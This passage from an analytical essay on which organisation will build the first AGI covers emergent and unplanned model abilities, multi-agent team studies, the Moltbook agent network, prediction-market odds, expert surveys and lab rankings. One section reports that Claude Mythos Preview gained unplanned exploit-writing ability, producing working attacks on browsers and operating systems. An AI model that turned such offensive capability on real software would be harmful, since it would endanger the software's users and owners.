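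Chance may also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that handled the longer sums well and one of models that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but performance within a single series of models could jump suddenly. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

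Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they partly reset a language model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times. They did not repeat the experiment at frontier scale, which would be extremely expensive. If the result holds at that scale, two labs with the same method and compute could end up with models that have different abilities, and which lab reached AGI first would depend partly on luck.

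Developers can sometimes predict an ability before it appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. From the results, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability without the extra training. That range is small compared with the roughly 100-fold increase in training compute that OpenAI used to make between generations.

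The scoring method therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

An ability can be unplanned without being sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers also call an ability "emergent" when a model was not explicitly trained to have it. This sense matters more than suddenness for the origin of AGI, because it concerns what the developer intended.

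In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack the software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

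The company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

The change was less dramatic at the lower levels of a test that gave partial credit. The researchers ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause at each one. At the two lowest levels, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. At the highest level, complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. The 20-step example suggests a possible reason, which is that a moderate improvement in each step of an attack can greatly increase the number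 of attacks that work from start to finish. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to combine such steps into complete attacks.

Outsiders disagree about how exceptional the model was. The UK's AI Security Institute called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, with some pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks.

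The ability was only partly unplanned. Anthropic wanted a model that was better at programming, and much of the knowledge that helps a programmer fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. The company had also tested earlier models for hacking skills, so it knew what to look for. But it had not aimed for such strong exploit-writing. A month earlier, its researchers had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the training because they cannot inspect the data.

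This case and the examples that Wei and colleagues collected show that unplanned abilities are common in deliberate projects. If AGI emerged this way, the lab could still test it and restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Why more agents may add little

A group can be more accurate than its members even if they never communicate. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right, which happens 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8% of the time, or about 68% in total. With 25 such agents, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

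The improvement depends on the agents making different mistakes. Five copies that share the same errors are all right or all wrong together, so their majority is still right only 60% of the time. Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of other models' answers, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

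If the errors of K judges have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, the panel is worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. If ρ is 0.44, nine judges are worth about two, and even a million would be worth only 2.3. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates that real panels can be this redundant. In that study, the best single judge outperformed the panel. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

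*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of shared errors. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A coordinator that always picked a correct model when there was one would therefore have beaten every model in the group. Liao and colleagues' theoretical case for networks of specialists assumes a router nearly this good. On the law questions, the models' answers alone were not enough to tell which model was right.

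### Teams against single agents

Agents can also divide up work and exchange information, which voting does not capture. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked in isolation and a program joined their results. In the second, an orchestrator directed them. In the third, they debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched budgets.

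| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Best team's relative change | Worst team's relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

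The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, but the differences between tasks were very large. Financial analysis splits easily into parts, such as news, company filings and the effects on operations, which different agents can study at the same time. Planning in the game does not split well because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, although both kinds of information were readily available, and the extra messages used up much of the team's budget.

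These results support part of the patchwork account, since its proponents also use a financial report as their example of what a group of agents can do. But researchers designed the teams, and coordination made a large difference. Teams whose agents worked in isolation performed worst on five of the six benchmarks. Anthropic also planned how to divide the work in its search for software flaws. Each copy of Mythos Preview started with a different file, and a final copy checked the reports.

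Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern continues, teams will add less as models get better. The rule is rough, since teams still did slightly better on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. The formula behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old.

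### Teams that simply use more computation

Many studies make teams of agents look better than they are by comparing a long discussion among several agents with one quick answer from a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of extra computation. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's work, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the group less accurate.

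Across the studies, teams beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. On average, teams scored about 4 points lower than single agents that could take several attempts or had the same budget as the team.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well as the teams or better. Tran and Kiela argue that an agent reading another agent's summary knows no more about the documents than one that reads them all and uses them perfectly, because a message can lose information but cannot add any. They therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or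 when the team uses more computation.

Communication helps more when agents start with different information. In an example based on one in *PACE*, three agents each hold a secret number, either 0 or 1, and have to say whether the total is odd. Any two can only guess, because the third number could make the total odd or even, but all three together can always answer correctly. The group has an ability that no member has, and a network of firms with private data might have many such abilities.

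Agents would still have to share what they know and use it properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which an open-weight model played several agents, each with part of the evidence. After debating, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. Larger teams can also be wasteful. In the software projects in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and token use per agent rose as teams grew beyond that.

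### Moltbook

Moltbook came closer to an undesigned network than any of these teams did. It is a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and no orchestrator gives them tasks. The site soon had over two million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) traced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments to only about 185,000 active ones.

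Researchers disagree about how much people were involved in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* notes continuing debates about human presence and whether accounts belonged to agents. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents joined with an API key (a code that identifies a program) and did not have to link their accounts to a human operator. A key cannot show whether an agent chose what to write or a person told it what to write. The security company Wiz called Moltbook a social network "any human can control". It is therefore unsafe to assume that an independent agent wrote every clever post.

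Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested whether the site had any collective intelligence, which they defined as a group doing better than its best member could alone. They placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary users, to post three kinds of task and then leave the others to respond:

- difficult reasoning problems, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test;
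- questions whose answers required combining information from several agents;
- simple exercises in coordination, such as counting in sequence.

The network did much worse on the reasoning problems than leading models did on their own. It also rarely combined scattered information, mainly because most posts received no replies. Agents that did reply often combined it correctly. Even the counting posts mostly went unanswered, and discussions across the site rarely went beyond a single reply.

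Some group behaviour did develop. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. These patterns show that agents affected one another, but they can arise without the group solving any problem that its members cannot. Votes can become concentrated simply because popular posts are easier to find and so attract more.

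Li and colleagues' results count against the idea that a large enough population of connected agents will become collectively intelligent by itself. They are weaker evidence against patchwork AGI, because Moltbook lacked the market pressure that is supposed to produce it. Nobody paid the agents for good answers, and no customers chose the combinations that worked best. The test also covered only the site's first few months, so a later network might behave differently.

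To show that general ability had arisen in an undesigned network, researchers would need to study agents with different owners that had found each other without a common plan, and give them new tasks in many fields. The group would have to beat both its own best member and a single agent with the same total computation. Beating the best member would not be enough, because five independent voters can do that without communicating. Researchers would also need records detailed enough to show that people were not supplying the answers or directing the work. Kim and colleagues' financial teams met the condition on computation, but on only one kind of work, and the researchers had chosen how the agents would cooperate.

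## What forecasters and surveys say about who will be first

Several forecasting websites ask directly who will build the first AGI. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 and has users divide 100% among a few companies and "other". Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a similar question called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

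| Site and date | People | Alphabet (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, spring 2025 | 51 | 20% | 31% | 16% | 67% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 58 | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 73.9% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 74.4% |
| Manifold, late 2025 | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 65% |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 81.1% |

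In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave "other" a 10.5% chance and the two remaining options a combined 8.4%. Anthropic's chance had risen by almost nine percentage points since November, mostly at the expense of organisations outside the top three.

The Manifold question has unusually detailed rules. The AI must be able to do at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 as well as a typical professional, although a broad consensus among AI researchers that AGI has arrived would override this test. The winner is whoever first reveals such a system in public, so a company that kept its AGI secret could lose to a slower rival. In a collaboration, the organisation that led the research wins, even if another one paid for it. If nobody has human-level AGI by 2030, whoever has made the most progress wins, so the odds are partly a forecast of who will be ahead at the end of 2029.

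In late 2025, Manifold traders gave companies of all kinds about a 90% chance of building AGI first, governments 9%, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers together 0.7%. A small start-up would count as a company, so the 0.7% doesn't measure a small team's chances.

### Few forecasters and a long wait

The two sites disagreed about the favourite in late 2025, and so did markets within Manifold. The Information reported around the same time that two other Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind. Each question had about 60 participants, so a few newcomers can change the order.

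By a later count in 2026, 98 forecasters on Metaculus had predicted who would develop AGI, and about 1,900 had predicted when it would arrive. The median forecast for its arrival was November 2030, but the question about who would develop it can stay open until the end of 2075. Forecasters may wait years to find out whether they were right, and they have no earlier AGI to learn from.

Traders also seem to rely heavily on current rankings. In spring 2025, another Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17%, Anthropic 14% and xAI 10%. Their odds of being first to AGI were then 31%, 20%, 16% and 12%. Traders gave almost the same odds for a contest that would end within months as for one that might last years. This is partly reasonable, because a leading lab has money and chips that help it stay ahead, but the lead can change quickly. The Deep View's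 *Prediction markets* reports that in December 2025, after a strong year for Google, bettors on Polymarket gave it a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Why the odds say little about unplanned emergence

Asking who will "develop" AGI assumes that someone will. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will emerge from a network of agents without anyone planning it, and a 65% chance that Alphabet, OpenAI or Anthropic will build it. If the forecaster expects Metaculus to cancel the question in the first case, they should give the three companies a combined 65% ÷ 80%, or about 81%, which is almost exactly the mid-2026 figure. A forecaster can therefore give "other" a low probability and still see a substantial chance of unplanned emergence.

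Manifold's question has no option for a network either. If the judge treated the network as a collaboration without a clear leader, whichever participant came highest in the list of options would win. OpenAI is at the top, so it would win if its models had taken part.

Solflare's prediction market *When will any company achieve AGI?* counts only a company's explicit announcement. Traders put the chance of such an announcement before 2031 at 73%. An exaggerated claim could satisfy the rules, and an AGI that no company announced would not count.

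Metaculus forecasters have also estimated how long AGI will have been online before the public learns of it, as judged by historians 50 years later. In October 2025 the median answer from 65 forecasters was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks. A lab could easily spend that long testing a model before announcing it. A general ability that developed gradually across a market might go unnoticed for much longer, so the forecasters were probably thinking mainly of a lab.

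### Companies and governments

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) is one of a set of questions about what type of organisation will build AGI first. In 2026 forecasters put the probability at 87% for a for-profit corporation and 11% for a government project. The forecast for a university was 4% in 2024. Different people answer each question, and the categories overlap, since a company could build AGI for a government.

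That overlap helps explain a much higher estimate for governments. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, describe a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They asked participants to assume that someone in the United States would, by the end of 2035, develop an AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. They counted its development as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop the project and acquired the finished model.

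On average, participants gave such a project a 34% chance of being first. They divided it as follows:

- The government leads a consortium of labs (14%).
- It hires one private contractor (9%).
- A government lab builds the system (4%).
- The government nationalises a company partway through (4%).
- It legally compels a company to build the system (3%).

A government lab would finish the work in only two of these cases, nationalisation and the government lab itself, which together make up 8%. This is close to Metaculus' 11%, although the two groups were forecasting different systems. In most of the other cases, private companies could still do the research and training. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about whether to credit the company or the government that directs it.

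The participants were also very unsure. Their average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%, and the policy experts gave a higher estimate than the forecasters, 40% against 28%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed them data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the important AI models, so the historical rate depends on which group is used for comparison. Few participants changed their minds after seeing the data and discussing it. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a separate study of historical innovations, gave an estimate of 30% to 31% after adjusting for high costs and international tension. One reader objected that it applied the idea of government control poorly.

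Metaculus forecasters expect a government project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes to begin in February 2028, well before their median date for AGI. Yet they give a government project only an 11% chance of building AGI first. They may expect it to start too late, or expect the companies working on it to get the credit.

### Expert surveys

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at a machine intelligence conference who would be first to develop it, and received 35 replies. Participants gave probabilities for industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". The first three got the highest estimates, with no statistically significant difference between them, and small groups generally got lower ones.

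Under "other", participants in this survey suggested that AGI could be an accidental product of a narrow AI project, or that nobody would be able to attribute its origin. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the sample was small and self-selected. The poll also took place the year before AlexNet, when people's expectations of how AGI would work were very different from today's. Of the 32 participants who answered a question about its design, eight expected something extremely close to a biological brain, such as a computer emulation of one.

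Later surveys have mostly asked different questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* covers how widely frontier AI will have spread by 2035, not who will reach AGI first. *Poll Results on AGI*, a community poll on the forum LessWrong, is more relevant. In that poll, 65% agreed that a leading lab would most likely develop AGI but that a smaller group still plausibly could. Because the statement combines two claims, the result does not show how likely people thought a smaller group was to succeed. In the same poll, 75% thought corporate or academic labs were likely to develop AGI before any state, but that item grouped universities with companies.

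Even a better survey would have limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts' answers change substantially with the wording and that nobody has a record of predicting AGI. Experts can also disagree widely about much more specific events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

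### Counts of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active AGI projects, most of them in universities or companies. All the larger projects were in the United States or allied countries.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the search with more sources, including databases of start-ups and software. They counted a project if it was working towards AGI and had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. They found 72 projects, of which 39 were at least partly in private companies, 15 in universities and three in governments. Thirty-two were based in the United States and five in China. Most were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

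The new search also found 25 projects that were active in 2017 but missing from the first survey, more than a third of the 70 now known to have been active that year. Six of the 25 had not been publicly visible at the time. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that about six more projects might be hidden in 2020. Small teams can escape notice, although a hidden project is not necessarily promising.

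The surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless they said they wanted to build AGI, because there were too many to review each one. The four largest projects on their list were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain. The survey classed a project with about 50 full-time staff as large. Four years later, OpenAI credited more than 200 people with o1 alone. Five American developers now use perhaps 38% of the world's working AI chips, so a list that counts a lone programmer and Google DeepMind as one project each is a poor guide to who is likely to succeed.

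Metaculus forecasters give about a quarter of the probability to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, the year after the second survey. If AGI is still many years away, the first developer could also be a company that does not exist yet.

### A forecast based on the labs' strengths

In early 2026, the forecasting firm FutureSearch tried to predict which company would have the best AI at the end of that year. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, it ranked five labs from 1 (best) to 5 on each of five factors.

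| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average rank, but the forecaster chose Anthropic because they thought talent and research automation mattered more than the other factors. With these ranks, Anthropic comes first only if those two each count more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. The forecaster expected the winner to be the lab whose AI did most to speed up its own research, and thought a lack of data and compute would not hold Anthropic back much.

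The choice of Anthropic looks right so far, as its Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in late November 2026. FutureSearch's compute ranking has been much less accurate. It put OpenAI fourth and xAI second, partly because OpenAI relied on other companies' chips while xAI was building its own data centre. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the most compute at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

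If Epoch AI's order replaces FutureSearch's compute ranks, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all average exactly 2.2. Any extra weight on talent and research automation then puts Anthropic first, so FutureSearch could have reached the same answer with a less extreme judgement. But a random choice among these three labs would also have been right a third of the time. Research automation may not have caused Anthropic's lead, and the best lab in 2026 may not be the first to reach AGI.
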